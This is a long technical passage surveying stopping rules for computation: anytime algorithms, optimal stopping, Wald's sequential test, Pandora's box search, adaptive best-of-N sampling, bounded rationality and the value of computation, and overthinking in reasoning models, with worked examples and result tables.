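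They compared this with Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic programme and tested one-step versions of both methods. One set of tests used the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In another, a simulated robot planned routes that became safer the longer it spent computing them.

| Test | Current run, looking ahead | Prepared profile, looking ahead | Current run, one step | Prepared profile, one step |
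|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman: value lost (lower is better) | 1.1–1.6% | 1.8–3.7% | 14–37% | 34–57% |
| Robot in an office: net value (higher is better) | 88 | 79 | 86 | 44 |
| Robot in mine S: net value | 88 | 56 | 87 | 53 |
| Robot in mine L: net value | 87 | 71 | 85 | 66 |

On the travelling salesman problems, looking more than one step ahead mattered much more than the source of the prediction. The source mattered more for the robot because its planner had diminishing returns, so looking one step ahead was nearly enough, and because its rate of improvement varied greatly between problems, which an average profile captured poorly. The dynamic programme gives the best decisions only if its profile is accurate, which explains how a simpler method could beat it.

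A later paper by two of the same researchers, *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms* (Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein, 2020), used reinforcement learning instead. A program learned from 5,000 practice problems whether to stop or continue at each combination of quality and time. On travelling salesman problems, its best versions lost 2–7% of the achievable value, compared with 9–15% for the dynamic programme. Versions that learned each combination separately, without generalising to similar ones, did worse than the dynamic programme in almost every test. The learning approach doesn't need a prepared profile, but it still needs many similar problems to practise on.

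### Where the scheme breaks down

All these monitoring methods need a measure of quality while the algorithm is running, which can be hard to get. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the length of a tour doesn't show how good the tour is. A length of 260 is nearly perfect if the shortest possible tour is 250 and poor if the shortest is 100, but the shortest length isn't known until the problem is solved. A common solution is to use a lower bound on that length. In their 2018 experiments, Svegliato and colleagues compared each tour with the shortest network of roads that would connect all the cities, which is easy to compute and never longer than the best tour. A written report has no comparable bound, so a monitor would have to estimate the report's quality, for instance with a score from another model. Any error in the score could make the agent stop at the wrong time.

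Profiles may also fail to carry over to new conditions. A profile built on easy problems is too optimistic for hard ones, and one that measures time in seconds becomes inaccurate on a faster or busier computer. Predicting from the current run reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Early in a run there is little data to extrapolate from, and a curve that assumes diminishing returns cannot predict a sudden breakthrough after a long stall.

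The scheme also assumes that answers don't get worse as the program runs. A program that searches for short tours can guarantee this by keeping the best tour it has found. It only has to compare the lengths of two tours, not know how far either is from the optimum. A program can't do this if it has no reliable way to tell which of two answers is better. Keeping the best answer also doesn't help if the world changes during the computation. Dean and Boddy consider a robot that takes its sensor readings once and then plans its response. The longer it plans, the more out of date the readings become, and earlier plans lose value along with later ones.

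### Reasoning models as anytime algorithms

A harness can interrupt a reasoning model by cutting off its chain of reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. The model will usually give one, so it is an anytime algorithm in the minimal sense that it can answer at any point. An anytime algorithm's answers should also improve with time, and whether the model's do depends on whether we look at many questions or a single one.

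Researchers can measure accuracy over many questions at different cutoffs and draw a performance profile. Even if this average rises smoothly, the answer to a single question may change abruptly. Suppose a model finds the right answer to half of the questions after 1,000 tokens and to the other half after 5,000. At 3,000 tokens its accuracy is 50%, although each question is either solved or unsolved. It should already have stopped on the first half and should continue on the second, but the average profile does not show which kind of question it is working on. The model may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and the harness cannot keep the better answer without a way to check them.

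A model given a token budget in advance is closer to a contract algorithm, because it may plan its reasoning to fit the budget and have no good answer halfway through. A harness could run it with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 tokens and so on, and return the answer from the largest completed run. The factor-of-four guarantee would apply only if the model kept to its budgets and gave better answers with larger ones. Developers can also train a model to answer well at any cutoff, which makes it more like an interruptible algorithm.

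Agents that act on the world are harder to interrupt. If an agent stops while it is rewriting a program, it may leave code that no longer runs. For an interruption to leave a usable result, the harness has to save working versions along the way and restore the latest one when the agent stops.

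## Optimal stopping rules

Deciding when to interrupt an algorithm is one case of a problem that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. Someone observes a series of uncertain events and, after each one, either stops and takes a payoff or continues, often with a penalty. The theory of optimal stopping is about finding the stopping rule with the highest expected payoff.

### Comparing stopping with continuing

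An agent should compare the payoff for stopping now with the expected value of continuing well, which means also making the best choice at every later step. If *Y(n)* is the payoff for stopping at step *n*, the value of having reached that step is

V(n) = max { Y(n), E[V(n + 1)] }

where E[V(n + 1)] is the expected value of reaching the next step, given everything the agent has observed. Hansen and Zilberstein's equation for monitoring an algorithm is a special case of this one, and the agent can solve both in the same way, by working backwards from the last step. Statisticians call this method backward induction.

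Backward induction becomes impractical when the best decision depends on the whole history. In the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, Ferguson points out that even 20 steps with 10 possible observations each produce 10^20 possible histories, which is too many for a computer.

Looking only one step ahead takes much less computation. The agent compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. It should continue if continuing comes out better, but the opposite result may be wrong, as it was for the algorithm that stalled before a large gain. Ferguson proves that looking one step ahead is enough when there is a last step and the problem is monotone, meaning that once stopping comes out better, it will do so at every later step, whatever happens.

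### One example in three versions

Suppose an agent receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It can accept an offer and stop, or reject it and lose it for good. Let *v* be the value of continuing after a rejection. The agent should accept any offer above *v*, so finding *v* gives the optimal stopping rule.

An agent that draws another offer with *v* to fall back on has a probability *v* of drawing something lower, which leaves it with *v*. Otherwise it accepts an offer that averages (1 + v)/2. The expected value of the draw is therefore

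v · v + (1 − v) · (1 + v)/2 = (1 + v²)/2

If each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, the agent subtracts 0.02 from the expected value of drawing again. If the agent discounts future rewards, it multiplies that value by γ. If it faces only a deadline, it calculates the value by working backwards from the last draw, which is worth 0.5 on average.

| Objective | Equation | Accept anything above |
|---|---|---|
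| Cost of 0.02 a draw | v = (1 + v²)/2 − 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | v = 0.95 · (1 + v²)/2 | 0.72 |
| Deadline, one further draw | v = 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Deadline, two further draws | v = (1 + 0.5²)/2 | 0.625 |
| Deadline, three further draws | v = (1 + 0.625²)/2 | 0.695 |

A constant cost leads to a constant threshold because the agent faces the same future after every rejection. As Ferguson explains in another chapter, *Applications. Markov Models*, the agent cannot recover past costs, so rejecting an offer amounts to starting again. Discounting also leads to a constant threshold, because it reduces the value of the future by the same proportion at every step. With a deadline, the threshold falls because each rejection leaves one fewer opportunity. The agent should accept only offers of at least 0.86 when ten further draws remain, and any offer on the last draw.

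The agent lowers its threshold only if it can see the deadline getting closer. If it instead faces a constant 5% risk of losing the chance to continue at each step, its expected remaining time is the same after ten steps as at the start, so the threshold stays at 0.72, just as it does with γ = 0.95.

An agent that writes drafts can usually keep the earlier ones, which changes the effect of a deadline. If extra drafts carry no penalty, it should write as many as it has time for and use the best. With four drafts, this gives 0.80 on average, compared with 0.74 if the agent cannot return to a draft it has rejected. If each draft lowers the payoff by 0.02, the agent should stop at the first one above 0.8, however many more it has time to write. The best score so far never falls, so the expected gain from another draft never rises. The problem is therefore monotone, and the agent only has to compare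 the expected gain from the next draft with the 0.02 penalty.

When rejected offers are lost, an agent that looks only one step ahead does badly. The next draw has an average net value of 0.48, so the agent accepts any offer above that. Its expected net result is 0.70, compared with 0.80 under the best rule.

### The secretary problem

The threshold rules above require the agent to know how good offers tend to be. In the secretary problem, an employer can only rank the candidates seen so far. *House Selling and Buying, Snell's Envelope*, a set of worked notes, applies the same idea to a buyer who can rank houses but does not want to judge them by price alone.

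In the standard version, the employer knows the number of candidates, meets them in random order and cannot go back to a rejected candidate. The aim is to hire the best candidate, and the second-best is worth no more than the worst. The best rule for a large group is to reject the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all those rejected.

To see why, suppose the employer automatically rejects the first fraction *x* of the candidates. The probability of hiring the best one is then about −x · ln x. This probability peaks at about 37%, when x = 1/e, or about 0.37. There is also about a 37% chance that the best candidate was among those rejected at the start, in which case the employer has to take whoever comes last.

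The 37% rule depends heavily on these assumptions. An agent that can score its drafts, return to earlier ones and use a good result that isn't the best has no reason to follow the rule.

### Wald's sequential test

An agent may keep collecting evidence until it has enough to choose between two hypotheses. In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test that does this while limiting the probability of each kind of error. After each observation, the agent calculates how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio is high enough or low enough. The test assumes that both hypotheses specify exact probabilities and that the observations are independent.

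For example, suppose a language model gives one of two answers to a question, A or B. We know that it gives its preferred answer 70% of the time, but not which answer that is. Starting from even odds, each A we draw multiplies the odds that it prefers A by 7/3, and each B divides them by 7/3. If we want odds of at least 19 to 1, we should stop when one answer has come up four more times than the other. The probability of error is then about 3.3%, and the test takes 9.3 draws on average. A majority vote with a fixed number of draws would need 19 for the same accuracy.

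*ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to reduce the number of samples needed for self-consistency, a method that samples a model's answer many times, often 40 or 64, and takes the most common one. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses the test to decide when to stop a debate among several models. In practice there are usually more than two possible answers, and their frequencies are unknown. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) extends the approach to any number of answers, using prior information about how often each is likely to appear.

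According to work summarised in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of draws that voting requires grows with the inverse square of the gap between the leading answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If a program can check the answers, halving the gap only doubles the number of draws. Voting identifies only the answer that the model gives most often. If the model reliably makes the same mistake, more draws will increase the test's statistical confidence in a wrong answer.

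### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a search among options that differ in cost and risk. In his model, each option is a closed box with a prize of unknown value, and the searcher pays to open it. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation price, as Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, explain. This is the value *τ* at which someone who already had a prize worth *τ* would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. If *X* is the prize in the box and *c* is the cost of opening it, then

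E[max(X − τ, 0)] = c

The searcher opens the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops when the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

Suppose it costs 0.05 to open either of two boxes. Box A certainly contains 0.6, so its reservation price is 0.55. Box B contains 1 with a probability of 20% and is otherwise empty. Its reservation price is 0.75, because a 20% chance of gaining 0.25 more than that is worth 0.05, the cost of opening the box. The searcher should open B first, although its prize is worth only 0.2 on average, and then open A if B is empty. This gives an expected net result of 0.59, compared with 0.58 for opening A and then B, and 0.55 for opening A alone. Opening B first is better because the searcher doesn't have to pay to open A if B contains the prize.

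The rule is optimal if the prizes are independent, the searcher knows their probability distributions and opens one box at a time, and the searcher cannot take a prize from a closed box. Fisch and colleagues had to relax the last condition when they used the rule to choose which language model should answer a question. In their version, opening a box means using extra computation to better predict how well a model will do, for instance by having it write the first 20 tokens of its reasoning. The program can also choose a model without this step. Finding the best plan is then computationally hard, so they used an approximation.

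On mathematics problems, the program had an average loss of 0.105, counting both worse answers and a penalty for using predictions. Using only basic predictions gave a loss of 0.117, and always getting better ones gave 0.128. A simpler method, which got better predictions only when models looked closely matched, did as well on mathematics and nearly as well on another of the three tests. It was allowed the same number of predictions as Weitzman's rule had used, so much of the benefit probably came from knowing how many to get.

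A company that sends requests to several models may not know the distributions. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, describe a method that learns the reservation prices from experience. They prove that, under certain conditions, its total loss compared with knowing the prices from the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero.

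### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

In best-of-N sampling, a program asks a language model for *N* responses to the same prompt and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, a second model trained to judge quality. Developers usually fix *N* in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, turn the choice of *N* into a stopping problem by treating each response as one of Weitzman's boxes. All the boxes have the same cost and the same distribution of scores, so they share a single reservation price, and the program should stop at the first response whose score reaches it.

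If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and 0.02 is subtracted for each response drawn, the threshold is 0.8, as in the earlier example. The program draws five responses on average, and the one it keeps scores 0.9 on average. Best-of-N needs nine responses to reach that average because it keeps drawing even after an early response scores well.

In practice the distribution of scores is unknown and varies by prompt, so a score that is excellent for one prompt may be ordinary for another. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the distribution from the responses drawn so far. They convert each score into a value between 0 and 1 according to how close it comes to the estimated top 1% for that prompt. The program stops only when its best response scores above a deliberately high estimate of the threshold, so it keeps drawing while the estimate is uncertain.

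The program was tested on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For all but the lowest quality targets, it needed 15–35% fewer responses than the fixed *N* that achieved the same quality. The reduction was largest for the highest targets.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. The program draws three responses, then updates its estimates after each new one. It stops when the expected gain from continuing no longer exceeds the penalty for drawing more. With Qwen2.5-7B and a limit of 32 responses, it drew 6.5 on average, about 80% fewer than the limit, and answered 54.0% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32. However, a smaller fixed *N* might have come just as close to 55.2%, so the comparison by Kalayci and colleagues is a better guide to what adaptive stopping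 saves.

An agent that learns the distribution of response quality as it samples can lower its standards even without a deadline. A run of poor responses is evidence that good ones are rare for that prompt, so an earlier response may become worth accepting.

Drawing one response at a time also takes longer than drawing them in parallel. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) penalizes waiting and limits the program to two batches. The program predicts how long the second batch would take from the time the first one took, so it accepts a lower score after a slow first batch than after a fast one.

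In simulations, their program matched the quality of best-of-40 at 10% lower cost when there was no penalty for waiting. Drawing responses one at a time with a known distribution could have saved almost 49%. When waiting was heavily penalized and larger batches took proportionally longer, their program saved 28%, compared with 10% for a version that ignored the measured time. When batch size made no difference to the time, the program saved less than 1%, because drawing everything at once was better.

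Batches can also change which options are worth trying. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every batch has a setup cost of 10 and each box costs another 1. Box A has a 10% chance of containing 100 and is otherwise empty, while box B always contains 9. Neither is worth opening alone, since A would lose 1 on average and B would lose 2. Opening both together costs 12 and gives an expected best prize of 18.1. Ranking boxes individually can therefore miss good combinations, and Dughmi and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is computationally hard. If the searcher can draw from the same boxes repeatedly, as with a language model, a version of Weitzman's rule still gives the best policy. The searcher treats each possible batch as a single box and repeats the one with the highest reservation price until a result exceeds that price.

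In all these methods, a program outside the model decides when to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tested whether models can weigh the penalties for continuing themselves. In one task, one of several boxes contains a prize of 1, and each check of a box multiplies the final reward by γ. With two boxes, one check locates the prize, so the agent should guess without checking only if its confidence exceeds γ. Even small models could reason about this kind of trade-off, but in two more realistic tasks, models struggled to account for such penalties without help.

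### When there is no best time to stop

Without a last step, there may be no best time to stop. The philosopher John Pollock's 1983 example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), is a bottle of EverBetter Wine that keeps improving forever. Whenever its owner drinks it, waiting longer would have been better, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

Suppose a wine's quality after *n* years is n/(n + 1), so it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and approaches 1. Lattimore and Hutter used the same rewards to show how an inconsistent agent can end up with nothing. Even a consistent agent has no best time to drink the wine unless something penalises waiting. An agent that looks only one step ahead always waits, and Ferguson notes that this is the worst rule in problems like this, because the agent continues forever and receives nothing.

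A deadline solves the problem, but the owner then waits until the last moment. A penalty of 0.02 for each year of delay makes year 6 the best time to stop, because a seventh year would add only 0.018 to the quality. Discounting with γ = 0.9 instead makes year 3 the best time.

Delay costs and discounting work here because the wine improves more and more slowly. If its quality grew by 12% every year, discounting with γ = 0.9 would not be enough because the discounted value would still rise by 0.8% a year. Discounting always works if quality has an upper limit. A constant delay cost works if the yearly improvement eventually stays below it.

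The owner could also settle for a wine that is good enough. With a standard of 0.95, the owner would drink it in year 19. This works for any standard that the wine will eventually meet, even if its quality has no upper limit. But the choice of standard is arbitrary, since 0.96 would be better and take only five more years.

The procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013, has a different cause. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave it to its later self. It leaves the button if it can prove that its later self will ensure that the button is pressed. The later self follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will ensure this. If the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed and does nothing. Every later self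 does the same, so the button is never pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, gave agents an axiom that lets them trust future versions of themselves that use the same proof system. They showed that this reasonable-seeming axiom can justify terrible decisions. Without the axiom, an agent that relies only on its own proofs has no general reason to trust a successor that reasons in the same way, because by Löb's theorem a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true.

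Unlike with the wine, there are infinitely many best times to press the button, since pressing it is worth the same at any step. If the agent pressed the button whenever pressing and waiting seemed equally good, it would press it immediately. But this rule would no longer make the agent press immediately if waiting had even a small advantage, such as time for other useful tasks.

A fixed deadline removes the paradox. The last self before the deadline has to press the button because no later self can, so the earlier selves are right to trust it. A deadline that moves forward with each step, such as "within the next ten steps", never forces any self to act.

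Discounting also prevents endless delay. Pressing the button at the next step is worth at most γ times as much as pressing it now, so the agent presses it now even if it trusts its later self completely. If waiting has some advantage, the agent may delay, but not forever. Each time it waits, it must expect its prospects at the next step to be worth at least 1/γ times its current ones, and they cannot keep growing at that rate if the prize has limited value.

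Settling for a good enough outcome may not stop an agent from putting off its task. An agent that is satisfied once it is sufficiently sure that a button will be pressed can be satisfied without pressing it, because it expects to press it later. The standard has to apply to what the agent has already done.

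## The cost of thinking and bounded rationality

The best stopping rules often require an agent to know the odds and do long calculations instantly. Research on bounded rationality deals with agents that have incomplete information and need time to think.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, doubted that people could do the calculations that economists attributed to them. He proposed that people often examine options one at a time and take the first that meets their standard, known as the aspiration level. He later called this method satisficing. Someone selling a house might set an aspiration level of $15,000 and accept the first offer above that.

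Simon also worked out the best price to hold out for, which follows the same threshold rule as in the earlier example of random offers. But to calculate it, the owner must know the probability of every offer on every later day. In Simon's simpler method, which needs no probabilities, the owner starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers until someone meets it. In general, aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

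Looking for a good enough option instead of the best one can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 continuations. In two test positions, a player looking only for a clearly winning line needed to examine fewer than 100.

### The value of a computation

Satisficing gives an agent no way to judge whether another minute of thought would be worthwhile. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard for this, called type II rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

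Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this standard to individual steps of reasoning. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from one more piece of computation, minus its cost. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value. If the agent will act immediately after a computation with cost *c*, then

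value of computation = E[value of best option afterwards] − value of best option now − c

Suppose an agent's best option is worth 0.7, and a minute's analysis has a 30% chance of showing that another option is worth 0.9. Otherwise the agent keeps its original choice. The expected value after the analysis is 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.76, a gain of 0.06. The analysis is worth doing if spending the minute lowers the payoff by 0.02, but not if it lowers it by 0.08.

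Analysis that cannot change the decision has no value, however informative it is. For example, if the best option is worth either 0.65 or 0.75 and no other option is worth more than 0.6, the agent gains nothing by working out which value is correct, because it will choose the same option either way.

Schwarz's *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* discusses a puzzle about why calculating is ever worthwhile. An agent that calculates first still ends up choosing one of its original options, and it could have chosen that option directly without the effort of calculating. Calculating therefore seems never to be the best choice under decision theory. However, the agent doesn't know in advance which option the calculation will rank highest.

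Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, treats the result of a calculation as uncertain, even if it follows logically from what the agent already knows. In one example, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent considers both outcomes equally likely, the prize is also worth $100 on average. Testing the number first would raise the expected payoff to $150, so the test is worth up to $50.

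### When one more step is not enough

A one-step rule, which judges each computation as if it were the last, also fails when two computations are useful only together.

Suppose an agent has an option worth 0.7 and an alternative that is worth 1 if two assumptions are both true and 0 otherwise. Each assumption has an independent 60% chance of being true, so the alternative is worth 0.36 on average. Each check of an assumption reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02. Confirming one assumption would raise the alternative's expected value only to 0.6, which is still below 0.7, so an agent that considers one check at a time stops immediately. But checking both gives the agent a 36% chance of gaining 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.108 before subtracting the checks. The agent needs the second check only if the first assumption is true, so the checks reduce its payoff by 0.032 on average, leaving a net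 gain of 0.076.

In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues explain that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes several computations. They also prove that the rule never continues when the best policy would stop. In a test with 25 options, the rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A rule that considered any number of further simulations, but of only one option at a time, did much better.

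The one-step rule can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald call the rule's central assumption "untenable in general", but their program based on it soundly beat a standard search method at Othello while examining far fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation, though a single run can go well beyond this limit. In one example, one option succeeds half the time, and the other has a success rate of either one-third or two-thirds, with equal probability. Knowing the second option's success rate would be worth 0.083. If each simulation of that option costs 0.005, the best rule is to stop once successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average.

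Now suppose successes and failures have alternated for 18 simulations. The agent has spent 0.09, more than perfect information was worth at the start. It should still continue, because its evidence is as evenly balanced as when it began and it cannot recover what it has spent. An agent that follows this rule therefore has no fixed limit on how long it may think unless its designer adds a deadline or budget.

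### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation also takes time. In the first example, the analysis had a net value of 0.04 after deducting 0.02 for each minute it took. If the agent needed two more minutes to work this out, it would gain nothing. It would also have to decide whether to spend those two minutes, and that decision would take time too, as would deciding whether to make it, and so on without end.

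Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes this regress as P, F(P), F²(P) and so on. P is the original decision, and each later problem includes the cost of solving the one before it but not the cost of solving itself. Conlisk recommends that economists model only P and F(P), since the later problems seem too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. But an agent that cannot find the best action may also be unable to find the best amount of thought, which is often harder to find. It might learn the right amount from many similar decisions, although Conlisk points out that this requires the right amount to stay the same from one decision to the next.

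Lipman offers a theoretical solution. The model starts with the agent's possible actions, then adds ways of choosing among them, ways of choosing among those, and so on. Lipman proves that if this continues long enough, possibly beyond any ordinary infinite sequence, another round adds nothing new to the list. The agent then takes whichever option on the complete list seems best to it. The sequence is a tool for the modeller, so the agent doesn't have to go through it. This shows that a theory of costly thinking can be consistent, but it doesn't give a working agent a procedure for deciding when to stop.

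### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer do the optimising. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better on average in the environments it is built for. The agent only has to run its program, so it doesn't have to justify each decision to stop thinking. If estimating the value of each computation takes more time than it saves, the best program won't make those estimates.

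The best program depends on the machine that runs it. Russell and Subramanian consider a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the sorter can use a rule of quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds or a rule of quality 0.7 that takes 7 seconds. The faster rule has a 50% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.25. The slower rule has a 30% chance, so its expected value is 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the slower rule is better, at 0.455 against 0.375.

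Finding the best program for a machine can be extremely difficult. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which. They could construct optimal programs only for much simpler machines, such as ones that run a fixed sequence of rules. Which program is best also depends on the designer's assumptions about the environment, so a program that is best for one mix of problems may do badly on another.

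### Thinking costs in people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people in an approach called resource-rational analysis. Researchers work out which mental strategy would give the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes, then compare it with what people do. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes such a strategy as a policy for choosing computations based on the person's current beliefs.

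Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues used this approach in 2018 to study anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to an initial guess. If each adjustment takes time, people should adjust less when delay is penalized more heavily, and adjust more when errors are. The researchers varied the two penalties independently and found both effects, which suggests that anchoring comes partly from a sensible decision to stop adjusting. Setting the penalties experimentally was important because a researcher who can assume any cost of thinking can make almost any bias look rational.

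### Language models that weigh the cost of information

The same trade-off arises when a language model agent decides whether to search, run a test or answer immediately. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett), the source of the earlier box-checking task, tested whether models handle this trade-off better when given explicit probabilities. It used Qwen3-8B in that task and two more realistic ones, all of which reduced the final reward for each information-gathering step.

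With three boxes, the model followed the best policy in 94% of cases when it knew the probabilities and could reason before acting. This fell to 23% without the probabilities, and to 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. In one case without reasoning, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and each check reduced the reward by 80%. The model should have chosen the 68% box immediately, but it checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then chose the 28% box.

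In the second task, the model answered 1,000 questions about little-known facts, either from memory or after one search. Searching multiplied the reward by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65. When the model always searched, it answered about 58% of questions correctly. With a factor of 0.3, the expected reward from searching is therefore about 0.17, so the model should answer from memory if it is more than 17% confident. With a factor of 0.6, the threshold rises to about 35%.

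| Method | Searches | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with reasoning and a confidence estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model searched almost every time, whatever the penalty for searching. With reasoning, it searched less, but the penalty still had little effect. It tended to search only when it had no plausible answer. The confidence estimate slightly increased the total number of searches but shifted them towards questions where the penalty was low.

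The model's own confidence was a poor basis for these decisions because it differed from the model's accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Most of this gap must have been overconfidence, since the model answered only 23% of questions correctly from memory. Adjusting the stated confidence to match past results reduced the gap to about 3 points.

The third task was to read a data file without being told its format. The model could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. File names gave hints about the format, and a small separate program learned to turn these hints into probabilities. Without the probabilities, the model always tested something before running any code, even when running code carried a smaller penalty than testing. Reinforcement learning on the task raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still always tested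 first. A model trained with the probabilities adapted to the relative penalties and averaged 0.268. Nearly all of the improvement came in cases where the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for testing.

The probabilities help only if they are reasonably accurate. When the researchers degraded them so that the option rated most likely was right 52% of the time instead of 67%, the average reward fell to 0.251, below that of the model trained without them. Confidently wrong probabilities reduced it to 0.203. These results come from one small model in simple tasks, and the much larger models available in late 2026 may make such trade-offs better without help.

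### Economical thinking and unlimited aims

An agent that limits how much it thinks may still want as much as it can get. Suppose an agent wants as many servers as possible and knows of plans that would give it 10, 100 or 1,000. If thinking takes a lot of time or computing power, it will choose the plan for 1,000 immediately, without looking for one that would give it more. It spends less time comparing plans, but it doesn't prefer fewer servers. Bounded optimality doesn't limit an agent's aims either, because the best program is still the one that achieves the most by the designer's measure.

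Satisficing can also leave an agent's aims unlimited if it is only a rule for ending a search. Simon's house seller accepts the first offer above $15,000, but if offers of $16,000 and $25,000 arrive on the same day, the seller takes the higher one. Because aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find, an agent that could easily get more servers would also come to expect more. Some researchers have proposed a different kind of goal as a safety measure, one that gives no credit for anything beyond a fixed amount.

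## Whether longer reasoning makes answers worse

A reasoning model can give a worse answer after running longer, unlike a true anytime algorithm. Researchers call reasoning for too long "overthinking". It is wasteful when the model continues although its answer will not improve, and harmful when the model continues and loses a correct answer. Wasteful overthinking is a reason to stop earlier only if the objective penalizes the use of time or computation, while harmful overthinking is a reason even without such a penalty.

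### Reasoning that adds nothing

The first problem researchers noticed with longer reasoning was waste. In 2024 Xingyu Chen and colleagues published *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a study of models like OpenAI's o1. According to the summary in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), these models wrote tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for a marginal gain in performance.

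The waste extends to harder problems. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) had six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters reason about 963 questions, 16 times each. They cut every chain of reasoning about once per 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times at each cut. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers.

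| Test | Reasoning after the best cut | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 79% | 1.8 points |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 61% | 17.0 points |

The models wasted most on MATH-500 and lost least there, so a long useless tail says little about harm.

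The last column also overstates the harm, because luck helps determine which of the many cuts scores best. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a GPQA question correctly wherever it stops. An average chain on that test has about 22 cuts, and with 16 answers at each, the best cut would score about 73% by luck. The method would then show a loss of 23 points, even though stopping early gains nothing. Guan and colleagues found that with only four answers per cut, the average loss over all tests would have been 11.1 points instead of 9.0, so using more than 16 would presumably lower it further. The overstatement is smallest where a model is nearly always right, as on MATH-500.

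### Counting lost answers

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, made two open models with 32 billion parameters reason for set lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait", and when it reached the set length, they made it answer. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-32B rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% by 16,000. The best length varied with difficulty, from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in MATH-500 to about 7,500 for the hardest.

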